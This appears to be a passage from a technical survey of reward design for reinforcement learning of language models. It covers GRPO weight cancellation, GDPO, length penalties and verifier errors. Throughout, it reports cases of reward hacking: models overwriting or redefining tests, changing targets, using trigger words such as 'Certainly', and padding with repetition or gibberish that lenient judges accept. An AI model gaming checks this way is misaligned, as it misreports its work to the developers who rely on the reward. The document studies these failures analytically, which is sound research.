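If all four answers are wrong, with the same lengths as before, the totals are 0, w, w and w. Their standard deviation is also proportional to w, so the weight cancels. The long response gets −1.73 and the short ones get +0.58 whether the length weight is 1 or 0.01. Cutting the weight to a hundredth to protect accuracy therefore doesn't reduce the push towards short answers on prompts that the policy always fails.

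If every answer in a group is wrong, a length term conditioned on correctness is zero for all of them, so the push toward shorter responses disappears. But if every answer is correct, the length term is the only part of the reward that varies, and its weight cancels again. This could explain the results for Efficient Reasoning. A model with 84% accuracy on MATH500 presumably produces many groups with only correct answers on problems of similar difficulty, and in those groups α = 0.05 gives the same advantages as α = 0.4.

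LASER, the method from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, may be protected by a length reward that saturates. It adds 0.5 to the reward of a right answer under a fixed token limit, so once all the right answers are under the limit, the term no longer pushes them to get shorter. A score based on the group's average length never saturates, because some responses are always shorter than others. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, LASER kept MATH500 accuracy at 83.9% with an average of 1,914 tokens and reached 31.0% on AIME 2024, although its length term had a larger weight than any in the Efficient Reasoning runs.

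### GDPO

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) examine the information that GRPO loses when it combines several rewards. Their first example is a group of two responses, each scored on two 0/1 rewards. The advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071 whether the responses' total rewards are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). (They divide by the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation would give ±1.) When the other response fails both rewards, a response that satisfies both therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that satisfies only one.

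Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation separately for each reward, then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}.$$

Totals of (0, 2) give advantages of ±1.4142, and totals of (0, 1) still give ±0.7071, before a final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts.

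GDPO also makes the weights matter again. In a group of all-wrong answers, the length term's contribution is now proportional to its weight, and the final step preserves the difference between that group and others. In the group with one long right answer, that answer's advantage shrinks gradually as the length weight approaches 1, but it is still zero when the weights are equal. The paper claims that GDPO gives non-zero advantages when one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), but these rewards are exact opposites, so their normalised scores cancel when added.

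The researchers compared GDPO with GRPO on maths problems, using 16 responses per problem and 500 training steps. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum in about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline and the longest response in each batch grew much longer, although the average length reward stayed close to its maximum.

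On AIME, where most of the original models' responses were over the limit, the final results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit before | Over limit, GRPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

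Accuracy fell in every case, but it mostly held steady or rose on the four other maths benchmarks, so the length term mainly hurt accuracy on problems that needed long responses.

### Lowering the weight and adding a condition

Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried to favour correctness by lowering the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. The share increased clearly only at 0.25. They conclude that a policy tends to maximise the easier reward whatever its weight, unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

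Conditioning the length reward on a right answer had a much larger effect:

| AIME, 7B model | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length reward for all answers | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, accuracy ended above the model's 55.4% before training, partly because more responses ran over the limit. With GRPO, accuracy rose only on AIME and stayed the same or fell by about a point on the other four benchmarks. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect with the condition in place, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of responses over the limit under both methods.

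Weight cancellation could explain three of these results. It would make GRPO insensitive to a length weight of 0.75 or 0.5 in groups of all-wrong answers. It would contribute to the early dip in correctness, because the push towards short answers would stay at full strength in those groups. It would also explain why adding a condition, which removes the push, helped AIME scores more than lowering the weight did. This explanation is an inference that Liu, Dong and colleagues neither propose nor test.

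Two details count against this explanation. The runs used dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses don't differ. If the filter compared only correctness, groups of all-wrong answers never reached the update. More importantly, lower weights also did little under GDPO, where the weight does not cancel within a group. A simpler explanation for both methods is that if many problems can be answered briefly with little loss of accuracy, any positive weight will eventually drive the length reward to its maximum, and a lower weight only makes it take longer. When the reward saturates in 100 of 500 steps, even a much slower rise can finish before the run ends.

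The cancellation doesn't explain GRPO's late decline either, since the length term was almost saturated by then and had little variance left. The researchers attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages, but no experiment isolates the cause.

Adding a term can also weaken control over length, because the terms' shares have to sum to 1. In a coding experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues used a reward for passing tests and a conditioned length reward, and added a third reward for programs that run without errors. Under GRPO, the percentage of responses over the length limit rose on three of four benchmarks, from 5.2% to 11.2% on one, even though the length reward and its weight had not changed.

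### Dropping the standard deviation

If dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weights, leaving it out might seem to solve the problem. The weights then keep their effect, but so does any difference in the range of the rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this on tool calling, where a model has to call external programs with the right names and parameters. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each method, with these average results:

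| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The difference in range may explain much of this. If the two rewards split a group in the same proportions, the correctness reward has 36 times the variance of the format reward. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the format signal when all the responses have the same correctness score, much as it enlarges the length signal when every answer is wrong. Without that division, the format signal stays small. But a weak signal should have left use of the format near its starting rate of 4.74%, so the fall to 0% suggests that something in the correctness reward also discouraged the required layout.

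Leaving out the standard deviation doesn't always cause such a failure. Gulhane and Indurthi also subtracted only the group mean, and adding a format reward raised most of their benchmark scores. A developer who leaves out the standard deviation should first put the rewards on comparable scales, since the written weights will then determine the balance between them.

### Multiplying instead of adding

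Li and colleagues replace the sum with a product. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the task reward by a factor S that falls with length, while the usual approach adds a length score:

$$R_{add}=V+\lambda S,\qquad R_{mult}=V\cdot S,\qquad S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average length in the group. For example, with α = 1 and λ = 1, a response of half the average length has S = 0.67 and one of one and a half times the average has S = 0.40:

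| Response | Additive reward | Multiplicative reward |
|---|---|---|
| short, right | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| long, right | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| short, wrong | 0.67 | 0 |
| long, wrong | 0.40 | 0 |

The sum favours short wrong answers over long wrong ones, and the product doesn't. Li and colleagues show the same thing for rewards between 0 and 1 by separating the multiplicative reward into its parts:

$$VS-\mathrm{E}[VS]=V(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S(V-\mu_V)-\mathrm{Cov}(V,S),$$

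where μ is the mean within the group. The deviation in length, S − μ_S, is multiplied by V, so length matters little when the task reward is low. In the additive version its coefficient is always λ. With a 0/1 verifier, the product is a form of conditioned reward, but it also works with the continuous scores of a learned reward model.

Multiplying the score by a length factor requires scores that are never negative. If a wrong answer scores −0.5, as in LASER's basic reward, a factor of 0.67 gives −0.33 and a longer answer's factor of 0.40 gives −0.20, so the longer wrong answer scores higher.

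In the researchers' comparison, additive runs lost task reward at every λ they tried, while multiplicative runs kept improving. After 800 training steps, the results for GR³ and several alternatives were:

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
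| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Efficient Reasoning, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Efficient Reasoning, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

GR³ used 32% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on AIME and 58% fewer on MATH500, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The multiplicative reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the full method also calibrates the penalty's strength to keep good responses from getting a negative advantage.

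Efficient Reasoning again shortened MATH500 answers by almost the same amount at very different penalty weights, as expected if the weight cancels in groups where every answer is correct. In such groups, GR³'s reward is S, and the penalty's strength also cancels when α is small. But GR³ didn't lose accuracy on MATH500, so cancellation can't fully explain why Efficient Reasoning lost accuracy.

### An exploit or a badly stated trade-off

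A policy that gives up correctness for brevity isn't obviously exploiting anything. If the reward weights the two equally, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long right one. If the developer chose those weights by mistake, the policy is following a badly specified trade-off, and the length term still measures what it should.

Whether it is bad to trade accuracy for shorter responses depends on why the length limit exists. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 9.1 points on AIME under GRPO in the NVIDIA experiments. Before training, 71.3% of its responses exceeded 4,000 tokens, so at most 28.7% could have been both correct and within the limit. After training, at least 52.1% were both. Training therefore raised accuracy by a factor of at least 1.8 for a service that cuts off responses at 4,000 tokens, but it was a loss for a developer who only wanted to save some computation.

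If the developer wanted the same solutions in fewer words, a quick guess counts as an exploit and the length term is at fault, as in the invented run. A developer can settle this by writing down how much accuracy they would give up for a given saving in tokens and comparing that with the trade-off training produced. If that trade-off matches neither the stated preference nor the weights, the group scaling may be the cause, and changing the weights may not help.

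Giving the length reward only to answers the verifier accepts brings the trade-off closer to what most developers want, but it makes the reward depend more on the verifier. Without this condition, a short wrong answer gains 1 point if the verifier accepts it by mistake, because it would have earned the length reward anyway. With the condition and a length weight of 1, it gains 2 points, one for correctness and one for length.

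The effect is largest when the verifier accepts right answers alongside the false positive. Suppose it accepts four responses out of sixteen, three long and right and one short and wrong. With no length term, all four have an advantage of +1.73. A conditioned length reward with a weight of 1 raises the wrong answer's advantage to +2.89 and lowers each right answer's to +1.18. If the verifier tends to accept short guesses by mistake, the conditioned length reward, which was supposed to protect correctness, helps those guesses displace the right answers.

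## Correctness checks that accept wrong answers

A verifier that accepts wrong answers does harm even when no length term depends on its verdicts, because a policy can exploit V when it is the only term in the reward. Researchers can't identify the accepted errors from training logs without outside knowledge of the task, so most of the evidence comes from runs where they had a more trusted check or introduced the fault themselves.

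### What counts as an exploit of the verifier

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) writes A(c) for the verifier's verdict on a response c and T(c) for the response's true correctness. Each is 1 or 0, so a false positive has A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of right responses that it rejects.

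Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is 1 − ρ⁻. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are right, so it equals 1 − q, where q is the hacked share defined earlier. Precision depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the verifier. With a false-positive rate of 10% and no false negatives, precision is about 98% if the policy is right 80% of the time, and about 53% if it is right 10% of the time.

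A single false positive is not yet an exploit. Let z be some feature of a response, such as a stock phrase or an edited test file. It is a trigger if the verifier accepts wrong responses more often when they have it:

$$P(A=1\mid T=0,\,z) > P(A=1\mid T=0,\,\text{not } z).$$

As noted earlier, an exploit also requires a policy that produces the trigger often enough. Other faults in V can resemble an exploit or hide one:

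- Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, so no feature of the response makes acceptance of a wrong answer more likely.
- False negatives push the training reward below true correctness, while false positives push it above.
- A wrong criterion means that the verifier's verdicts are accurate but T itself is not what the developer wanted. The constraint checks in Yoon and colleagues' experiments had this fault.

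What counts as a false positive also depends on the criterion. Ray ran 60 wrong answers through math-verify, an open-source checker, and it accepted ten. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not in the required final-answer form. A developer who cares only about the value might call those answers correct.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

If errors are random, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. The difference is

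$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the part of the reward that right and wrong answers share. On average, the remaining signal is J times the signal from a perfect verifier, before GRPO rescales it by dividing by the standard deviation. With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ = 0.5, so the signal is half as strong but still favors right answers. The signal vanishes at J = 0 and favors wrong answers when J is negative.

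Some policies can learn from very noisy verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The kind of error also mattered in a code generation experiment with J = 0.3, where the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

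Rising accuracy is poor evidence that a verifier is sound. In one surveyed study, even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B.

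### Triggers the policy can reach

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested triggers directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on arithmetic tasks, where correctness is easy to compute, and planted false positives in the checker. Gupta and Joshi report three of the results:

- When the checker accepted responses containing "python", accuracy on a single attempt ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.
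- When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.
- When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

The damage tracked the extra reward a response earned with the trigger, multiplied by how often the policy produced the trigger before training.

The reward gained from using a trigger depends on how often it works and how often the policy solves problems without it. Suppose that using the trigger means giving up a real attempt. If the policy solves 30% of problems, a trigger that always works raises average reward by 0.70, and one that works half the time raises it by 0.20. Once the policy solves more than half the problems, the second trigger earns less than a real attempt, so it can spread only before then.

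How soon training can reinforce a trigger depends on how often the policy produces it at the start. With 512 responses per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a trigger that appears once in 10,000 responses turns up about every 20 steps. If the verifier accepts that response and rejects the other fifteen in a group of sixteen, the response gets an advantage of +3.87. Training can't reinforce a trigger that the policy never produces, even if the verifier would accept any response containing it.

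Saturation could explain why an exploit can end in either a plateau or a collapse. Once every response contains a trigger that always works, the verifier accepts everything and V provides no further signal. Accuracy then stays at whatever level the policy had reached, which may be 64.3% if responses still include real attempts alongside the trigger, or nearly zero if they don't.

With a trusted check at every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a trusted check at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

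*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives evidence that the amount of verifier error poorly predicts the outcome of training. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control rule allows or blocks a request, citing the features that mattered. The rules were small enough for a program to compute those features exactly. Before training, the researchers measured how often each imperfect verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They then trained for 150 steps and scored the results with the exact check. The true score was 0.731 at the start.

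| What the verifier rewards | Prefers the worse explanation | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the features that matter | 0% | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the features that matter, extra ones free | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

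The verifier that checked only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, but the policy didn't exploit it. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so the reward saturated and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. The two verifiers that ignored surplus features made fewer ranking errors but did more harm, because the policy could raise its reward by citing more features. In one late example, it cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. This padding would not have shown up in a log of response length, because word counts remained unremarkable.

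### Rule-based and model-based checks

Rule-based checkers compare answers by means of programmed rules and mostly err by rejecting. Verifiers that are themselves language models accept more phrasings, and with them more wrong answers. The rates below come from studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, and J is calculated from them:

| Verifier | Test | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
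| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | sets with synthetic wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern because it mostly rejects. Some rule-based checkers are exceptions too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues trained models on puzzles that involve working out a general rule from examples. The checker applied its test correctly, but the test covered only whether an answer gave each example the right label, not whether it stated a general rule. The models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and from about step 250 their reward and true performance diverged.

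A systematic error in a rule-based checker can also be harmless. One audit found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. A policy can hardly exploit this without nearly solving the problem.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based maths checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. On four maths datasets, precision was at least 0.99. Average recall was 0.86 for a checker that mainly compares strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for two that can interpret mathematical notation. On a set of general science questions, precision was still at least 0.98, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. The checkers also rejected a larger share of stronger models' right answers, so a checker that is adequate for one model may limit the training of a stronger one.

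### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse model

Huang and colleagues then tested how these errors affect training. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, a set of maths problems, using GRPO with no KL term. The control used only a rule-based checker. In the other runs, a small language model reviewed each answer the checker rejected and could accept it instead. This hybrid design is meant to recover false negatives, but any wrong answer the language model accepts earns full reward.

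One run used an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second judge. Another used the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Precision and recall below come from tests before training on DeepscaleR problems. The benchmark score is the average over six maths benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Benchmark score | Training reward against audit |
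|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 0.995 | 0.935 | 55.0 | close throughout |
| With the original language model | 0.986 | 0.968 | 57.3 | close throughout |
| With the fine-tuned language model | 0.983 | 0.973 | 55.6 | diverges near step 450 |

For the audit in the last column, the researchers sampled 1,000 training queries at each checkpoint, generated responses, and had GPT-4o compare them with the reference answers. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the audited reward eventually fell steeply. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed, but the table doesn't show this because it includes only the best checkpoint.

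Most outputs that exploited the verifier were either a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text. The rule-based checker would have rejected both kinds, so the second judge must have accepted them.

GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). But GPT-4o can accept contentless answers, with an average false-positive rate of 14.6% in one study that Gupta and Joshi survey. The audit may therefore have overestimated correctness late in the run, in which case the real gap was wider.

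The precision and recall figures did not predict the collapse. The two language-model verifiers differed by 0.003 in precision, and the one with higher recall failed. The figures came from tests on a strong model's normal responses, which presumably included few single characters or passages of gibberish.

Tests with deliberately meaningless or manipulative answers were somewhat more informative. Huang and colleagues found that generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before their verdict, accepted some kinds of bad answer up to 77.9% of the time. Two discriminative verifiers, which output a verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds. When the researchers trained against one of the discriminative verifiers, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the audited reward. However, that run lasted about 550 steps, only about 100 steps past the point where the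 other run went wrong.

It is harder to explain why the policy never exploited the original language model, which accepted 23.6% of answers consisting of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. The researchers suggest that their policy was not strong enough, but this seems doubtful because the same policy did exploit the fine-tuned version, which was only somewhat weaker. The policy may have come across the trigger in only one of the runs by chance. The prompts also differed, at least in the tests before training. The original model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, while the fine-tuned model's prompt included the question. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

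Results on other data repeat the pattern, and they include a third language model, general-verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned for the same job:

| Training data | Benchmark | Before training | Rule-based alone | With Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model | With general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
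| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On the science questions, training with the exploited verifier left the model slightly worse than before. But general-verifier, which is also generative and fine-tuned, outperformed the rule-based checker on all three datasets, so the results don't support a general rule against such verifiers. They show that replacing only the verifier, with the policy and data unchanged, can create or remove the hacking, which is strong evidence that V is the cause.

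### Faults that researchers built in

Attribution is easiest when the researchers know in advance what the flaw is. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns both. Instead of solving the problem, it can change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward is a format reward plus 1 if the returned test passes. A separate program, whose result is not used in training, checks the expression against the original problem. A response counts as a hack if it passes its own test but fails this check.

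Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO, all using the same flawed verifier. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the real task. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked in about 60% of its responses after training, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed its own test, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its responses, nearly always by overwriting the test, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on the Qwen model, hacking stayed near zero.

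The verifier term V is flawed by construction, but the hacking had more than one cause. Making the test file read-only would stop a policy from overwriting it, and cleaning the examples also stopped this model from doing so. A developer who found that cleaner examples solved the problem could easily conclude that the verifier was sound, even though the next model trained against it might exploit the same flaw.

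One fix is to subtract a penalty p from the reward for each hack. In this environment, a simple file comparison can detect every hack, because cheating always requires an unauthorised edit. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. GRPO's rescaling may explain why some hacking remained. In a group with only hacks and failures, a hack earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0. If p is below 1, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − p, so the hack gets the same positive advantage as with no penalty. A penalty of 1 or more removes that advantage.

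Khalifa and colleagues also mention a related environment, built on LeetCode programming problems, with a loophole that lets the model overwrite the tests. The reward is correctness plus a small bonus for putting the answer in a Python code block. The prompt includes the evaluation function's name but not the fact that the model's code can redefine it. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By the end of training, about 79% of its answers to test problems passed only because they replaced the evaluation function. Another 14% were correct but also replaced it, so counting only accepted wrong answers would underestimate how often the model did this.

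The format term can be ruled out as the cause of the hacking for two reasons. Replacing the evaluation function doesn't increase the bonus, since a code block scores the same whatever it contains. A control run with the same reward but the loophole closed also had a hacking rate of about 0%, so the bonus alone did not produce the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* has no such control for its format reward, but the first reason applies there too, because honest and hacked responses can both follow the required layout.

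Even when a checker has a known flaw, not every wrong answer it accepts is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with some of the tests hidden. One model returned fixed outputs for the visible inputs, which is clearly a hack. In a similar test on LeetCode problems, another model wrote a reasonable general algorithm that missed a boundary case. Both answers passed the visible tests but failed on other inputs. A language-model monitor separated hacks from genuine mistakes, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial (kappa from 0.60 to 0.81). By its count, hacks made up 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's visible-test passes before training and 41% afterwards.

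### Leaky tests that the policy did not exploit

Even when a verifier accepts many wrong answers, hundreds of steps of training may not make the problem worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, examined the original unit tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. These tests accepted 15.30% of the base model's programs that more extensive tests rejected. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. Reward from false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

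In Wahi's terms, there was a proxy gap but little or no amplified gap, probably because each false positive depended on the tests for one particular problem. A wrong program that passes a weak test for sorting a list doesn't help with a problem about dates, so the policy had no general trigger to learn. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, the same edit to the test file works on every problem.

The number of wrong programs that pass the tests is itself uncertain. On inspection, only about half of the supposed false positives turned out to be wrong, because the more extensive tests had rejected some correct programs. A developer comparing two test suites can therefore mistake false negatives in the stricter one for false positives in the other.

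A more capable policy may still exploit leaky tests. In a separate audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacker that revised its attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. An attacker looking for errors can find some that ordinary training would rarely reach, so this figure measures how often an exploit could be found, not how often training produces one.

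### Judge error and rubric error

Open-ended tasks have no reference answer, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, and have a language model judge which ones each response meets. The reward may be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves something out and a poor response meets every criterion. A stronger judge fixes only the first problem.

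Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To measure judge error, they compared the training judge's decisions with those of a panel of frontier models. Gupta and Joshi report these results for a weak judge:

| Rubrics | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

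During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited by mistake rose from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend.

To look for rubric error, the researchers used judges that did not see the rubric. These judges preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts, even though the policy had trained against the strong judge. The criteria had evidently rewarded something other than overall response quality, and accurate judging did not prevent this.

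This design attributes reward hacking well, but it relies on language models at every stage. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, and another of the surveyed studies estimates that nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes. A panel could therefore share an error with the judge it is checking. The judges without a rubric may also have biases, such as favoring a certain length or style. Gupta and Joshi list this study among several whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

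Yoon and colleagues' experiments are a simpler case of a wrong criterion, because a program can check constraints such as a word count with little error. Quality fell by 2.05 points out of 10 on prompts where the model newly passed the check after training. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after, so the decline did not come only from meeting constraints it had previously failed.

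### A repair that the policy exploited

Before settling on the bounded probability bonus described earlier, Yoon and colleagues tried a more direct repair. They reasoned that a good answer should be likely given the request alone, without the constraint. So they added a bonus that rises with the response's average log-probability per token, ℓ, under the reference model:

$$R = V + 0.1\,e^{\ell}\quad\text{if } V>0,\qquad R = 0\ \text{otherwise}.$$

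Here V is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (out of 10) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| With the direct bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| With a bonus that has a floor but no ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| With the bounded bonus | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

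The direct bonus made quality slightly worse than no bonus. The policy had learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell from 0.713 before training to 0.177. Repetition raises ℓ because ℓ is an average over tokens and repeated text is easy for a language model to predict. For example, if a 200-token answer averages −1.5 per token, adding 800 tokens of repetition at −0.1 raises the average to −0.38.

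The bonus had little weight. Average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which raised the bonus from roughly 0.02 to 0.05. But when every response in a group satisfies the same constraints, the bonus is the only part of the reward that varies, and GRPO enlarges the difference, as it does with a small length weight. Granting the bonus only when V was positive didn't prevent the exploit either, since a response can meet a constraint and then repeat itself.

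The most visible symptom was that responses more than tripled in length, although the reward contained no length term. When the constraint checks were the only reward, responses shrank to 152 tokens, so the verifier did not cause the increase. A length penalty would limit the repetition, but it would also add to the pressure towards short, empty answers that the constraint checks already created.

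## The penalty for drifting from the reference model

Yoon and colleagues' bonus rewarded text that was likely under a reference model, and the policy earned it by repeating itself. The KL term also uses a reference model, but it penalizes differences between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's. When computed correctly, it never adds to the average reward. It can still cause problems if it is estimated badly or if it affects length and style, and it may be too weak to keep the policy from exploiting the other terms.

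### From log-ratios to a divergence

For each token of a response, the training software computes the log-ratio

$$k_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. The sum of these over a response is the log-ratio k of the whole response. It is negative whenever the reference model gives the response a higher probability than the policy does.

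Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reference model gives each 50%. The log-ratio is +0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second. The policy picks the first token more often, so the average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about +0.19.

The average of k = log(π/π_ref) can't be negative as long as the policy itself generates the samples. For any number k, e^(−k) is at least 1 − k, so the average of e^(−k) is at least 1 minus the average of k. Since e^(−k) is π_ref/π, its average over the policy's samples is the sum of π × π_ref/π, which is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, or 1. The average of k is therefore at least zero.

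At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are usually identical, so the penalty is zero. After that, the penalty can only lower the average reward, so it can't account for any part of a rise since then. If the logged KL averages clearly below zero over many responses, something is wrong with the estimate.

### Estimates that pay the policy

The proof fails when the software generates text under different settings from those it uses to compute probabilities. If it drew the two tokens above equally often but still scored them at 80% and 20%, the average log-ratio would be −0.22. In general, if μ is the distribution that the text really comes from,

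$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[k]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{ref})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The estimate is negative whenever the reference model assigns the sampled text a higher probability than the policy does. The reward subtracts β times this estimate, so a negative estimate increases the reward.

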